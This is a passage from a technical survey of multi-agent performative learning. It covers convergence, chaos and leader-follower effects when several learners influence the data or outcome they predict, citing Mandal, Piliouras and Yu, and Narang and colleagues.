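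Sahitaj and colleagues experimented with a game in which players must avoid crowding together and with a set of congestion games. The environment's response substantially affected convergence, and the natural gradient methods handled it better than the ordinary gradient method.

### Stable mixtures with several players

Mandal assumes neither a potential nor smoothness, but gives a guarantee only for a mixture of policies. Every player runs the single learner's weighted version of Hedge without knowing the others' updates. For each player, an equal mixture of all the joint policies they deployed then meets the single-learner bound on the local gap, with A replaced by that player's number of actions. This holds for any game and any response. Adding players doesn't weaken the bound, because each player's gap concerns only that player's own deviations.

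The mixture is over joint policies, so the players' draws are correlated. To reproduce the mixture after training, they would need a shared signal that indicates which round to replay.

Local stability can be misleading here even if the environment never changes. In Mandal's two-player version of the survival chain, player 2 chooses at each stage which of player 1's two directions is dangerous, and wins whenever player 1 dies. In one possible mixture, player 1 always randomises evenly, while player 2 picks one direction with equal probability at the start and makes it dangerous at every stage. The local gap is zero, but with the earlier numbers, always going left would again raise player 1's survival rate from about 35 to about 55 per cent.

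With one learner and a hostile environment, no mixture could eliminate that gap. The two-player result is weaker, because this game does have a globally stable solution. If player 2 also randomises afresh at each stage, player 1 survives 35 per cent of the time whatever its policy, and neither player can gain by deviating. The mixture has the same average behaviour, but player 2 makes the same choice at all ten stages, which player 1 can exploit by deviating.

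For games with a potential in each environment, Mandal proves a global guarantee for independent gradient steps. The remaining gap is at most about

8κ√(2Sn)·ε_L,

for n players, where ε_L limits how quickly the potential responds to the deployed policies and κ compares how often different policies visit the same states. With two players and ten states, this is about 51κε_L. Since κ is at least 1 and no gap can exceed 10 at γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε_L is below about 0.2. It also assumes exact gradients, and Mandal leaves a version for sampled data open.

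### Many predictors of one outcome

Learners can also influence one another through an outcome that all of them are trying to predict. Several navigation apps forecast the same traffic, for example, and drivers who follow the forecasts change it. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a simple case in which n predictors estimate an outcome y from a list of features x. Predictor i uses weights θᵢ, which are at least 0 and add up to 1, and predicts θᵢ·x. The outcome is

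y = (θ₀ − Σ λᵢθᵢ)·x + noise.

Here λᵢ is predictor i's influence, not an occupancy measure. The minus sign means the outcome moves away from the predictions, as when drivers avoid a road that the apps predict will be busy. L is the sum of the influences.

Each predictor tries to reduce its squared error by exponentiated gradient, a relative of Hedge that multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient. The predictor holds the outcome's response fixed, so it follows the direct gradient. In this model, that doesn't make the resting point worse, because if no feature is redundant, the only performatively stable set of weights also gives the lowest possible total error.

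Whether the predictors reach the stable weights depends on their learning rate η. For given influences, Piliouras and Yu prove that the predictors converge to these weights if their learning rates are small enough, under mild technical conditions. But for any fixed learning rate, the dynamics can be chaotic when total influence exceeds some level, even with two features. They are chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense, which means that there are uncountably many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. The proof of chaos covers the case where predictors share a learning rate and start with the same weights.

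In their simulations, the two features are independent with variances 3 and 7. If p is the weight on the first feature, each round changes its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

−α(p − 0.7), where α = 20η(1 + L).

The stable weight is therefore 0.7. Near this value, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.21α, so the weight settles only if α is below about 9.5. If each predictor has an influence of 1 and η is 0.05, eight predictors can settle but nine can't. Adding predictors has the same effect as increasing the learning rate, because they all correct the same error at once and the outcome responds to the sum of their corrections.

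When the weight first loses stability, it may settle into a regular cycle rather than become chaotic. Piliouras and Yu found chaotic behaviour at L = 14 and η = 0.05, where α is 15. Starting from 0.2, the weight goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The chaotic behaviour persisted when the predictors estimated their gradients from samples. With smaller learning rates, the weight converged to 0.7 despite the noise. At L = 14, the formula above gives a limit of about 0.032 for η.

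As in the earlier replicator cycles with linear rewards, the average matches the equilibrium. It is exactly 0.7 as long as the weight stays away from 0 and 1, so averages would hide the problem completely. But the predictions are worse: at L = 14, their expected squared error is about 690 when the weight is 0.39, compared with about 474 at the stable weight.

### How much influence is too much?

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives sufficient conditions for convergence in a wider class of games, where each player's data depend on everyone's decisions. If no player is at the edge of the allowed decisions, every player's direct gradient is zero at a stable equilibrium, and every player's total gradient is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

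Their conditions use the number

ρ = √(Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²),

where γᵢ now measures how strongly player i's data respond to the players' decisions, βᵢ how strongly the data affect that player's gradient, and α how sharply the losses curve. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and repeated retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ each round. The proof is a contraction argument like the one for a single learner, with curvature in place of regularisation. For repeated gradient steps of a particular size, they prove convergence if ρ is below about 0.29.

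If the ratio βᵢγᵢ/α is 0.4 for each of n players, then ρ = 0.4√n, so retraining is guaranteed to converge with six players but not with seven. The condition behind this guarantee is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining might still converge with seven.

Gradual learning can settle even when full retraining does not. In the simulated example with variances 3 and 7, fully refitting the weights each round multiplies the weight's deviation from the stable weight of 0.7 by −L until the weight reaches 0 or 1. Retraining therefore settles only if L is below 1. Exponentiated gradient with η = 0.03 still settles near the stable weight at L = 14, because each predictor corrects only a small part of the error between observations of the outcome.

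Narang and colleagues also give methods for finding a Nash equilibrium, but these need the game to be strongly monotone when the data's response to decisions is included, a much stricter requirement. In one method, each player alternates between estimating how decisions affect its data and taking a gradient step with that estimate. Narang and colleagues leave open how stable equilibria and Nash equilibria compare with the best joint outcome in general. For the patrollers, the Nash equilibrium lies between the stable one and the joint optimum.

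Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem on no-regret learning to several players with essentially the same proof. As with a single learner, a mixture of the models the players deployed can be stable without the sensitivity condition, however sharply the data respond to the models, but the models themselves may never converge.

### Learning at different speeds

So far all the players have updated at similar rates. If one is much slower, the others can adapt fully between its updates, which gives it the chance to act as a leader.

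Suppose patroller 1 changes her policy once a year, while patroller 2 and the offenders adapt within weeks. Patroller 2, who allows for her own effect on the forecasts, settles at 1 − p₁/2. If patroller 1 compares whole years with one another, she finds that her payoff is

1 + 1.5p₁ − p₁²,

which is highest at p₁ = 0.75. She then earns about 1.563 and patroller 2 earns about 1.531, whereas each would earn 1.556 in the Nash equilibrium. By committing to more visits to A, patroller 1 makes her colleague go there less.

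Being slow isn't enough. If patroller 1 compares the two sites within each year, she follows the direct gradient. A keeps giving her the higher reward, so she goes there more and more often until she always does. Patroller 2 then splits her shifts evenly, and both earn only 1.5.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies a classifier and the people who adjust their data in response to it. Natural learning rules can converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium with either side as the leader, depending on how often each side updates. In the linear and logistic regression problems the paper examines, both sides can do better when the people lead than when the classifier does, whereas the patrollers gain from leading and the other side loses.

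Speed matters less if the players are learning about something that their behaviour doesn't change, because a slow learner then has no one adapting to it. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* studies this case, and its results also hold when beliefs update much more slowly than strategies.

Learners may also be able to choose how quickly they adapt. Each patroller would rather adapt more slowly than the other, but if each waits for the other to adapt, neither leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* assumes fixed speeds and leaves strategic choices of speed for later work.
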